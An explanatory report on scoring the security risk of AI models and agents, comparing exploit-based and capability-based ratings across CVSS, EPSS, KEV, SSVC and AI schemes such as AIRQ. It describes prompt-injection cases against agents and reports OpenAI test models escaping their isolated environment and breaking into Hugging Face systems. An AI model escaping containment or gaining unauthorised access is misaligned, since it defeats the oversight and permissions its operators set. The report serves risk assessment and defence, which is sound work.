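# Scoring the risk of AI systems by demonstrated exploits or by documented capabilities

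## What can a risk score for an AI system count?

A risk score for an AI system is a number or grade for how much harm a buyer or security team should expect from it. Security companies publish these scores for AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and for AI agents, which are systems built on a model that carry out tasks using tools such as an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A score can draw on the public record of demonstrated exploits, which are attacks publicly shown to work against a named system, either in a test or in a real incident. It can also draw on what the system is able and permitted to do, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

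Counting demonstrated exploits and counting documented capabilities can produce very different scores. For example, suppose a company could install either of two AI agents for its programmers. Both can read the programmers' email, run commands on their machines and send data to the internet. Researchers have published three exploits against the first agent, but nobody has studied the second. A score that counts exploits would rate the first agent as riskier, while a score that counts these capabilities would rate the two equally.

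Two AI agents might have the same permissions, while published work demonstrates exploits for three flaws in the first and none in the second. The first is clearly worse if the score counts demonstrated exploits, but they tie if it counts permissions. The chance of a break-in next month is harder to judge. An attacker can start from the published work on the first agent, but its vendor may have repaired all three flaws by then. The second agent may contain the same flaws, unrepaired because no one has looked for them.

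A score can also combine demonstrated exploits with documented capabilities. *AIRQ Introduction*, by the security company Adversa AI, explains how the company rates AI agents this way. Raters grade ten aspects of an agent's exposure from 0 to 4 based on its design, then add points, in amounts the designers chose, if someone has published an attack on that particular agent. If two agents both start at 4 on some aspect, one that nobody has studied stays at 4.0, while one with a recorded flaw can reach the maximum of 5.0. A lack of recorded flaws never lowers the starting grade.

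### Flaws, exploits and records

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use to cause harm. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. In versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, it let attackers run their own code without logging in. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, in this case to make Langflow run the attacker's code. A proof of concept is an exploit built to demonstrate the flaw, often so that the vendor can fix it.

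Exploitation in the wild is the use of an exploit by real attackers against real targets. The Langflow flaw had reached that stage by August 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to the government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attacks as exploitation, even those against decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders, so a vulnerability can officially be "exploited" without any victims. It does not count the publication of a proof of concept, which can make an attack more likely but does not show that anyone has attacked or will attack.

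The Langflow flaw is listed as CVE-2026-9198. A CVE is a public identifier and record for one known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let authorized organizations, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers. The organization whose area of responsibility fits best gets the first opportunity, and this is often the vendor of the flawed product. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must itself decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct someone else to assign the identifier. If the vendor has no numbering authority, MITRE, a US nonprofit that helps run the program, typically assigns the identifier as a last resort. SC Media advises finders who want a quick answer to supply the product's name, the version, the type of flaw and a readable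 description.

The finished record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, describe the flaw in prose, give its type or cause if known, and cite at least one public source outside the record. The same rules apply to AI products, and an assigner may not reject a flaw solely because the technology is AI.

Still, the most common attack on AI agents, prompt injection, does not fit well in a scoring system built for faulty code. In prompt injection, text planted in material an AI system reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the hiring software approves the candidate instead of assessing the document. There may be no faulty line of code to repair. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the British government's cybersecurity center, traces the problem to language models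 themselves, which it says are a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favor genuine instructions or try to detect planted ones, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The center prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a system with legitimate authority that an outsider can trick into acting for them.

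### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the result would be if an attack worked, and likelihood is how probable a successful attack is. Risk combines the two, and the usual textbook formula multiplies them. A flaw that lets an intruder erase a hospital's records is severe even if only two people could ever reach it, but its risk may be lower than that of a flaw that exposes calendars to anyone with a browser.

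People often confuse severity with risk, partly because the field's best-known score, CVSS, looks like a risk score but rates severity on a scale from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, explains its use of CVSS in *Vulnerability Metrics* and says that it "is not a measure of risk".

Multiplying also makes low scores ambiguous, as Hofer, Fischer and Baader concede about their own scores for the security company Snyk in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*. A low score can mean that the model resisted the attack, or only that the attack would have done little damage. By their formula, an attack with a third of the maximum impact that succeeds every time gets the same score as a maximum-impact attack that succeeds about 13% of the time. A company deciding what to fix first might want to treat those two attacks quite differently.

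Likelihood has two parts, the chance that anyone tries an attack and the chance that it works. Laboratory tests mostly measure the second. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which contestants attacked AI agents through planted text, in 41 scenarios that the organizers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Contestants knew more about each agent than attackers outside the competition usually would, so the researchers describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability rather than a rate of real attacks. Hofer and colleagues, who use an automated attacker with a fixed budget, call their scores a *lower* bound, because a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

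Both descriptions are partly right, since extra knowledge inflates a success rate and limited effort deflates it. "Upper bound" is probably too strong, because a better contestant could have raised those figures too. Neither design can measure how many criminals will try, which is the part of likelihood that EPSS, a forecasting system for ordinary software flaws, attempts to estimate.

### What gets the score: a flaw, a product or a model

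CVSS applies to a single flaw. Adversa AI scores a whole product, an AI agent with its default settings, and Snyk's researchers score a model. A score for one of these does not apply to the others.

A language model is unusual to score because it has no list of flaws. In ordinary code, a given vulnerability either exists or does not, so an auditor can hope to find it or rule it out. Hofer and colleagues point out that a language model is a probabilistic function over an effectively unbounded range of inputs. Testers cannot try every input, and examining the model's internal numbers reveals very little about how an agent built on it will behave. They can, however, measure how often attacks succeed for a given amount of effort.

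Even that needs a setting, so the Snyk team tests every model in the same four roles (chatbot, coding agent, human resources agent and personal assistant), keeping the tools, data and instructions for each role the same across models. In their snapshot of August 16, 2026, on a scale up to 1,000 where lower is better, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra scored 152 as a chatbot and 91 as a human resources agent. Its overall score was 83, below all four of its role scores, because the researchers aggregate by type of harm instead of averaging the roles. The roles differ in their attacks as well as their tools, so the spread between role scores does not isolate the effect of the setting. It still shows that a single risk score for a model combines results from several imagined products.

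The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with a scorecard for models, has come to a similar view from experience. Companies now deploy models with agents and connectors to outside tools, so assessing the model alone misses a substantial part of the attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can reach and influence a system. The two agents described at the start might well run on the same model. They would then share a model score, even if all three published exploits came from careless code that the first vendor wrote around the model.

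### Two senses of capability

"Capability" can mean reach or skill, and a score needs to distinguish them. Reach is the tools, data and permissions an agent has. It largely determines the blast radius, the damage a system could do once compromised. Coding agents have a lot of reach. SecurityWeek describes them as sitting inside the software supply chain with access to secrets, deployment pipelines and signing keys, which a software maker uses to prove that a program is its own. Skill is what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

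When an attacker targets an AI system, the system's reach matters most. A mediocre model that holds signing keys is a valuable target because the attacker already has a plan and needs only the access. When the attacker uses the system as a tool, its skill matters most, and the permissions that a company gave its own copy of the model are irrelevant. How much that skill helps depends on who is using it, and written tests can overstate its practical effect. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the work.

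More skilled AI systems are not necessarily easier to exploit. On Snyk's scale, OpenAI's GPT 5 scored 221, GPT 5.2 scored 136 and GPT 5.5 scored 92, so the newer models resisted these attacks better. This comparison covers only one company's models and one automated attacker, but it is a reason not to use a single "capability" figure for both senses of the word.

The two senses can also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment and had broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats this as a case where dangerous skill and misaligned behavior converged. No outside attacker was using or attacking the models. They used their skill to gain access that nobody had granted. A rater who relied on the list of permissions would have missed this. The case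 shows the difference between documented capability, which is what public documents, code or tests reveal, and latent capability, which is everything the system could do or be made to do, whether or not it has been shown.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence that an attack threatens a given system comes in roughly four grades. The weakest shows that the attack is possible in principle. The British center's argument about instructions and data provides this grade of evidence for every agent that reads outside text, so it cannot distinguish between the two agents in the example.

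The next level of evidence is a demonstrated attack on a similar system. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days, and that all four attacks relied on the same flaw. This is the best evidence available for an agent nobody has studied. How much it should count depends on how similar the systems are, and raters disagree about that. Adversa AI can use evidence about a whole class of agents to set the starting grade but never adds penalty points for it.

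The third thing a score can count is an attack on the system being scored. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on Amazon's coding agent that could leak sensitive data after a user opened a workspace containing an attacker's material and sent the agent a message. With this evidence, scorers no longer have to infer the risk from similar systems, although the finding may hold only for some versions or settings.

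The top rung is use in real attacks, which the Langflow flaw has reached. The evidence for prompt injection is less clear. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents, which shows intent but no damage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions, plus about 3,300 more from two search services that scan internet-facing machines. In the web crawl, the site's own operator had planted about four in five of the instructions, and many served to protect content or detect bots. When the researchers tried such instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. This evidence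 includes attempts on real websites and some success in the laboratory, but no documented victim.

A higher rung means more confidence that an attack works, not that the attack would do more damage. The most damaging attack on an agent may well be one that people have so far only argued is possible.

### Why the record is a sample

A flaw enters the public record only if someone looks for it, finds it and makes it public, and for a CVE an assigner must also agree that it is a vulnerability. Flaws drop out at each step. The CVE Program is voluntary and covers only publicly disclosed flaws. Under its rules, assigners should not give identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an agent that a bank builds for its own staff. They should also not normally treat getting past an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. Many filters against prompt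 injection plausibly fit that description, so a researcher who defeats one may have nothing to register. The rules urge disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other parties need to act, but a vendor that quietly repairs an agent on its own servers could decide that neither applies.

Counting CVE identifiers does not give the number of flawed products either. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, while a product with two flaws that engineers could fix separately should get two.

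Deliberate searches also miss things. Khodayari and colleagues searched roughly half of one monthly crawl of the web for 3,963 known phrases. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 proved genuine when checked, so about half were false alarms. The search also could not find planted instructions that used phrases not on the list.

The three published exploits for the first agent show that people found at least three ways in. The second agent has none, but a rater would see the same zero for a well-built agent and for a terrible one that nobody had examined. This ambiguity causes scrutiny bias, the tendency of little-studied systems to look safer because fewer of their flaws have come to light. To interpret the zero, a rater would have to know how hard someone had looked for flaws, and a CVE record has no required field for that.

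## How do software vulnerability scores treat flaws that nobody has been seen to exploit?

Security teams faced a similar problem long before anyone rated AI agents. Most recorded software flaws have no known exploit, and a team with thousands of them still has to decide which to fix first. Four systems help: CVSS scores severity, EPSS forecasts exploitation, the KEV catalog lists exploited flaws, and SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses several facts about a flaw to recommend an action.

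All four need a flaw that somebody has already found, and EPSS and KEV also need it to have a CVE identifier. None of the four would produce a result for the unstudied agent in the earlier example, which has no recorded flaws. But they show how designers have handled a smaller gap in the evidence, where people know about the flaw but have seen no attack.

### CVSS: severity with an assumed exploit

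FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS). In version 4.0 (2023), an analyst starts with eleven base metrics. Five describe the attack: how close the attacker must get (from anywhere on the internet to physical contact with the machine), whether they must defeat built-in defenses, whether success depends on conditions such as timing, what privileges they need beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both on the flawed system and on any systems beyond it.

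None of the eleven metrics depends on whether an exploit exists. The analyst assumes that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, and scores the damage as the reasonable worst case. A separate, optional metric accounts for evidence of exploits, and its effect on the score has changed considerably between versions.

In version 3.1 it is a multiplier. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the National Vulnerability Database that NIST runs, multiply the base score by three numbers, for the maturity of the exploit code, the state of any fix and the confidence that the flaw is real, and then round up to one decimal place. If the analyst leaves the fix and the confidence undefined, only exploit maturity changes the result:

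| Exploit code maturity | Multiplier | A base score of 9.8 becomes | A base score of 5.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | 0.91 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Proof of concept | 0.94 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Functional | 0.97 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| High, or not defined | 1.00 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, a flaw is rated "unproven" if no exploit code is available or an exploit is only theoretical. It is rated "high" if the code works in every situation, or if an attacker needs no code and the details are widely known. An "unproven" rating lowers the score by at most 9% compared with a "high" one, so a flaw that starts at 9.8 is still "critical", the top category, when nobody has ever shown how to exploit it.

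Version 4.0 uses a table of scores instead of a fixed multiplier. To build it, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived scores from their rankings. An analyst looks up the score for a flaw's group, then adjusts it for the flaw's position within that group. Exploit maturity helps decide the group, so the same evidence can change some flaws' scores much more than others'.

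FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* rescores a flaw with a base score of 9.3 as a company adds defenses around it. One set of defenses lowers the score to 7.3, or to 6.4 if the only known exploit is a proof of concept. A different set lowers it to 5.4, or to 2.0 if nobody has reported a proof of concept or an attack. Under version 3.1, the same lack of evidence would have lowered a 5.4 only to 5.0.

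A missing exploit can now lower a score by more than half, so it matters what counts as missing. Version 4.0 has four values for exploit maturity. "Attacked" covers reported attacks, successful or not, and tools that simplify exploitation, even privately held ones, so a flaw can be "attacked" before anyone reports an attack. "Proof of concept" means that exploit code is public but the analyst knows of no attacks or such tools. "Unreported" means that the analyst knows of no public exploit code, attacks or such tools. "Not defined" is for an analyst who has no reliable threat intelligence, and FIRST scores it exactly like "attacked".

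That default is a sensible answer to the problem of the ambiguous zero. A flaw gets the lower score only if someone has looked for reports of exploits and attacks and found none, and a team that never checked has to assume the worst. But the check is fairly weak, because it relies on other people's reports and doesn't require anyone to have tried to exploit the flaw and failed. A flaw in an obscure product that both researchers and attackers have ignored would easily get the lower score.

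Most people never see the lower score. Vendors and public databases usually publish only base metrics, because FIRST leaves exploit maturity for the organizations that run the software to assess. NIST likewise supplies base metrics and leaves the rest to users. According to FIRST's guide, only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, so the great majority of published scores are calculated as if an exploit existed when none is known.

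### EPSS: a forecast learned from past attacks

For every published CVE, EPSS gives the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit it in the next 30 days, and a percentile that ranks this probability against those of other CVEs. The first version could run in a spreadsheet. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict exploitation in the first year after a flaw's publication (Jacobs, Romanosky, Suciu and colleagues, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). Later versions use machine learning and far more data. The current version, announced for June 15, 2026 in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

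FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes how the forecasts are made. The maintainers collect facts about each flaw, such as its type and whether Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, has a module for it, along with the date each fact became public. They also collect daily evidence of attempted exploitation from decoy machines, intrusion detection systems and software on individual computers. They train a model on 12 months of this history to find which facts tended to come before attacks. Each day they update the facts and run the model again. The version released in 2025 added web discussion of flaws to the inputs, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which also reported evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws a month.

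A flaw with no known exploit still gets a score, which forecasts exploitation based on what happened to similar flaws. If an attacker could use the flaw to run code remotely, and similar flaws were attacked within weeks, the score can be high before anyone has published an exploit.

When someone publishes exploit code for a flaw, the flaw's EPSS score does not change by a fixed amount. A classifier finds and categorizes the code, the result goes into the model with the other facts, and the size of the change depends on what followed similar publications in the training data. Bad news does not always have to raise the score. FIRST points out that adding a flaw to KEV might make attacks on it less likely, since defenders hurry to repair it, or more likely, since attackers read the list too. By contrast, the designers of Adversa AI's evidence penalty and the CVSS multipliers chose the amounts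 themselves.

To give exploit evidence more weight, the EPSS maintainers tried several ways of giving the model data on how often attackers had already used each flaw, but they rejected them all. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a proposal published by NIST, reproduces an EPSS document that explains why. The maintainers write that either someone has seen a flaw exploited or nobody knows whether it has been. But a model trained on such data treats the unknown cases as unexploited. Past exploitation became such a strong predictor that the other facts had little effect, and any flaw without a recorded attack got a low forecast.

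This is the field's most direct evidence of what happens when a score relies heavily on recorded attacks. Because past attacks predicted future ones well, the model came to give lower scores to flaws with no recorded attacks, even if attacks on them had gone unrecorded, though nobody designed it to do so. The maintainers also considered raising the score to 100% after an observed attack, but decided against it because past exploitation does not guarantee more of it and any other adjustment would be a "magic number". They prefer that users let direct evidence of exploitation override the forecast.

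The model uses some information about past attacks, although Mell and Spring call it "blind to past exploitation". FIRST lists membership of KEV among the model's inputs, and a flaw gets onto KEV because someone exploited it. This input records exploitation as a dated event, but only for the small share of flaws on the list.

EPSS can also miss attacks because its maintainers learn about them from sensors, which they say "only report what they are programmed to look for". If no sensor can recognize an attack on some type of product, the training data will show no attacks on such products, and the forecasts will be low even if attacks are common. Sensors may well miss planted text that misdirects an AI agent, since it can look like any other text. EPSS also gives no forecast for a flaw without a published CVE record. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security's *Research* page reported at least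 1,983 such flaws. Each had an identifier and a public advisory, and some had a public exploit, but the official CVE list still had no record of them.

### KEV: a list with no entry for "unknown"

KEV is simpler, because a flaw is either on the list or off it. Mell and Spring give three conditions for entry besides evidence of exploitation: the flaw must have a CVE identifier, it must matter to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure, and users must be able to do something about it, such as install a patch or apply a workaround. US government agencies then have to act by a deadline, which in 2025 was usually two weeks. A listed flaw normally stays on the list permanently.

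A flaw can be absent from KEV for several reasons. Nobody may have exploited it, or someone may have done so without CISA knowing. The affected product may be a game that no government office runs. A flaw that attackers are using can also stay off the list because there is no patch or workaround to recommend. Mell and Spring therefore describe flaws outside such lists as having an unknown status, and KEV gives them no score.

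In December 2024, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog had 1,228 entries, roughly 0.5% of the approximately 260,000 CVEs. An earlier study that Mell and Spring cite found that attackers had exploited about 5% of vulnerabilities. Some of that tenfold difference comes from KEV's narrower scope, but nobody knows how much of the rest comes from exploited flaws that should be in the catalog and aren't.

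### SSVC: a decision tree with exploitation near the root

SSVC, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, recommends an action instead of giving a numerical score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead through a decision tree to the action. In CISA's version, the questions cover the state of exploitation, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether the attack would give partial or total control of the system, and how much it would harm the organization's mission and public well-being. The four possible outcomes are "Track", which means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule; "Track*", which means doing so while watching it closely; "Attend", which means repairing it sooner than usual; and "Act", which means repairing it as soon as possible.

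The exploitation question has three possible answers. "Active" requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using the flaw. "Public proof of concept" applies if exploit code is public, or if the flaw is of a type with a well-known method of exploitation, even if nobody has written code for that particular flaw. "None" covers everything else.

If a flaw would give an attacker total control of a system and severely harm the mission, but the attack is hard to automate, the outcome is Track* with no known exploit, Attend with a public proof of concept, and Act with active exploitation. If the attack were easy to automate, the outcome would be Attend both with no known exploit and with a public proof of concept. No flaw can reach Act without active exploitation, however severe it is. A flaw that attackers are using can still be rated Track if the attack is hard to automate, gives only partial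 control and threatens little harm.

SSVC thus lets a dangerous flaw with no known exploitation rise close to the top priority on its properties alone, but reserves the most urgent response for flaws under attack, which is a reasonable way to ration staff time. The tree has no separate answer for a flaw that nobody has checked, so a hurried analyst may enter "none" where a CVSS 4.0 user would leave the metric undefined and get the worst-case score. The rule about well-known methods reduces this problem, and it would matter for AI agents. An analyst could argue that prompt injection is now a well-known method, so an agent exposed to it belongs under "public proof of concept" even if nobody has publicly attacked that agent.

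Forecasts can also partly make up for the lack of observed attacks. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, from the Carnegie Mellon center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, recommends EPSS as a possible input to SSVC decisions. A team could then give a flaw higher priority because attacks on it look likely, without waiting for the first one.

### Estimating the exploitation that no list records

Mell and Spring wanted to know how many exploited flaws are missing from lists like KEV. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses only a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation.

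They divide the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into periods of 30 days and take the score from the first day of each. If *p* is that score, then 1 − *p* is the chance that nobody observed exploitation during the period. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of no observed exploitation in any period, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability of at least some:

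LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁*w*₁) × (1 − *p*₂*w*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ*w*ₙ)

The weight *w* is 1 for a full 30-day period and proportionally smaller for an unfinished one, so 15 days count as 0.5. Suppose a flaw scored 0.10 in its first period and 0.20 in its second. If both periods are complete, LEV is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.28. If only half of the second period has passed, the weight reduces the second score to 0.10, and LEV is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.19.

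Small forecasts can add up to a high LEV. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites. Its EPSS score was zero for the first three of the 20 periods they used and never rose above 0.16, but its LEV was 0.70, which means an estimated 70% probability that someone has seen an attack on it. A team that checked only the daily forecast would have considered the flaw minor each time. Several hundred flaws had a LEV close to 1, and many of them were missing from the lists of exploited flaws that Mell and Spring tested.

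LEV may not be the lower bound that its "≥" sign implies. Mell and Spring argue that past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely, so EPSS scores, which mostly ignore past exploitation, will be too low for flaws that attackers have already used. That seems right, but if the scores are correct on average, they must also be too high for flaws that attackers have never used. The LEV formula depends on those flaws because at each step it needs the chance of a first observed attack, given that there have been none so far.

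In an extreme case, 100 flaws all score 0.05 every month, and attackers exploit the same five each time. The monthly forecasts are perfectly accurate, since 5% of the flaws come under attack each month. After 20 months, however, the formula gives each flaw a 64% probability of having been exploited, which implies about 64 exploited flaws when there are only five. Real attacks are less regular (FIRST calls exploitation bursty and often sporadic), so the actual error should be smaller, but calling the result a "lower bound" still looks too confident.

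Mell and Spring warn that the formula could amplify small errors if it wrongly treats the periods as independent, and that EPSS scores might be too high. They also say that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would take data on exploitation that is not public. LEV implies that 1.5% of CVEs published since March 2023 have been exploited. Going back to February 2022 raises the figure to 4.7%, close to the earlier study's 5%, and including all CVEs raises it to 14.6%. These totals do not show whether LEV's estimates are accurate. Older flaws have had more time to attract attackers, and the older EPSS versions were less accurate, as Mell and Spring point out, but errors that accumulate with each period would also make the figure rise.

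They suggest taking the highest of three numbers for each flaw: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on KEV. Under that rule, a missing record never lowers a flaw's priority, and a long history of modest forecasts can raise it. They do not propose LEV as a replacement for KEV, since even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would contain no more than 60% of KEV's entries. There are so many low-probability flaws that attackers end up using quite a few of them, and LEV cannot be used to identify which ones.

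### What changed at the National Vulnerability Database in 2026

All of this depends on someone working out the basic facts about a flaw. For years that was largely the job of NIST, which aimed to analyze every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST gave up that aim on April 15, 2026 (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

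NIST now prioritizes CVEs that are in the KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, or in critical software (The Hacker News, 2026). An executive order defines critical software largely by what it can do, such as run with elevated privileges, use privileged access to networks or computing resources, or control access to data. All other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled them for analysis. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the same category.

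A flaw with no observed attack can therefore still get NIST's full attention, but only because of the software it is in. A flaw in an operating system's core qualifies without any exploit, while the same flaw in a niche product that no federal agency uses qualifies only if CISA learns of an attack and adds the flaw to KEV. In effect, either evidence of exploitation or the reach of the product is enough. An AI agent that can run commands on a company's machines might count as critical software under the definition NIST uses, though its maker could dispute that.

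NIST's earlier guidance told its analysts to assume the worst when a vendor withheld details, so a flaw published with no details would score 10.0. NIST now gives no score to a flaw it has not scheduled for analysis. The flaw may still have a score from the organization that assigned its identifier, which is often the vendor. Even for the flaws it does analyze, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score to that organization's. Some flaws have no score from anyone. The security company VulnCheck told The Hacker News that about 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025 still lacked a CVSS score.

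Companies can easily overlook a flaw when fields in its record are empty. Many find flaws with software that compares installed programs against lists of affected products and sorts the matches by severity. If the product list is missing, the software may not find the flaw, and if the score is missing, it may rank the flaw last. EPSS is somewhat better protected against these gaps because, since version 4, its maintainers have used details from the CVE Program's records as a backup.

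The pressure on NIST has grown since April. Empirical Security reported in the autumn that the number of CVEs had doubled in a year, and in a later article that disclosures had more than tripled, while the number of exploited flaws had not kept pace. Microsoft published 1,408 CVEs on a single day, more than it published in all of 2025. If attackers use only a small share of the new flaws, NIST's priorities will usually look sensible. Anyone who thinks NIST has passed over a serious flaw can request an analysis by email, but only if they have already noticed the flaw.

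## How do AI rating schemes combine capability with demonstrated attacks?

AI agents can be rated on their capabilities before any flaw is known, because vendors usually describe what an agent can do before anyone publishes an attack on it. Existing schemes range roughly from those that give a system no score until someone has demonstrated an attack to those in which attacks don't affect the score.

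### From exploit-only to capability-only

KEV is based on demonstrated exploits. Its nearest equivalent for AI models is a proposed rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do things its developer wants it to refuse. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers founded, has proposed grading jailbreaks in the style of CVSS. The grade would depend on the capability an attacker gains, how easy the jailbreak is to deploy and its scope. The scheme would have nothing to grade in a model with no known jailbreak. Capability still matters, because a jailbreak can't give an attacker abilities the model lacks.

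OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It requires an identified flaw, but more than half of the final score can come from the capabilities of the agent that has the flaw.

Schemes that rely on the rater's own tests, such as Snyk's, fall near the middle between scoring by capabilities and scoring by exploits. They require demonstrated attacks, but the rater carries them out, so an exploit published by someone else doesn't affect the score until the rater adds it to the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance is extending RiskRubric, its scheme of this kind, from models to agents and MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools and data). Partner organizations will run their own testing engines under a method the alliance governs.

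AIRQ, Adversa AI's scheme, which grades an agent's design and then adds points for published attacks, is closer to the capability end. *ACRS*, from Gamut, a vendor of tools for governing AI agents, is at the very end. An assessor rates four things on a three-level scale: how much the organization depends on the agent, how much the agent can do before a human approves, what data and tools it can reach, and how bad the consequences of failure or abuse could be. Multiplying the ratings gives a score of up to 81.

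The ACRS calculation doesn't include published attacks. Because it multiplies ratings, one low rating can also sharply reduce an agent's score. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3, an agent the company could easily manage without scores only 27, even with the highest ratings for autonomy, access and potential harm. That is below Gamut's high-risk band, which starts at 37.

### AIRQ: grades for design, penalties for evidence

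*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rates 100 agents for Adversa AI. It was published on June 3 and was still the current edition in late November. Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls the rating independent, but the company sells security testing and runtime protection for AI agents, so it gains if buyers conclude that agents are dangerous. The company does publish its formulas, so anyone can recompute a score from the grades.

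The grades are harder to check. Adversa AI says that a chain of AI systems collects public documents about each agent, assigns the grades and reviews them, and that people then examine flagged results and approve the final list. The company concedes that two raters could grade the same agent differently and that its weights reflect editorial judgment.

Each agent gets an attack surface score from 1 to 10, a blast radius score from 1 to 10 and a defense score from 0 to 15. The attack surface score combines ten weighted factors. Tool execution counts for 15%, external data for 14% and user input for 12%. Memory and orchestration (how the agent chains steps together) count for 10% each. Reasoning, planning, interaction with other agents, and configuration count for 8% each, and output processing counts for 7%.

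A factor's base grade is 0 if the agent has no such feature and 4 if the exposure is severe. The penalty depends on the strength of the published evidence, and the total can't exceed 5:

| Published evidence | Penalty | Base 2 becomes | Base 3 becomes | Base 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Someone described an attack but did not demonstrate it on this agent | +0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
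| Researchers demonstrated an attack in a controlled setting | +1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| A CVE with a CVSS score below 7.0 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| A CVE scoring 7.0 or more, a real-world incident, or an attack that needs no action by the user | +2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When a factor's base score is 4, the cap makes the three highest penalties identical, so a laboratory demonstration counts as much as a real break-in. This happens only for the factors where the agent is already most exposed. Adversa AI adds penalties instead of multiplying so that evidence can still raise the scores of the worst factors, but the cap limits the increase to one point.

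The base grade can depend on demonstrated attacks as well as design. A rater can give a 4 because someone has demonstrated an attack that needs no action by the user. The same demonstration also adds the +2.0 penalty, so it could count twice.

The table has no row for failed attacks by researchers. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe", but an agent that withstood years of attacks would get the same +0.0 as one that nobody had attacked. The table also doesn't cover repairs.

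Raters calculate the attack surface score by doubling the weighted average of the adjusted grades, which converts a scale with a maximum of 5 to one with a maximum of 10. An agent with no published attacks can score at most 8.0, even if every factor has a base grade of 4. Only agents that people have publicly attacked, or described attacks on, can score higher.

Adversa AI also gives an attack surface score of at least 4.8 to any agent that reads untrusted content, can access private data and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, because planted text can make such an agent leak private data. The minimum applies regardless of an agent's defenses or any published attacks on it, and 98 of the 100 agents meet the conditions.

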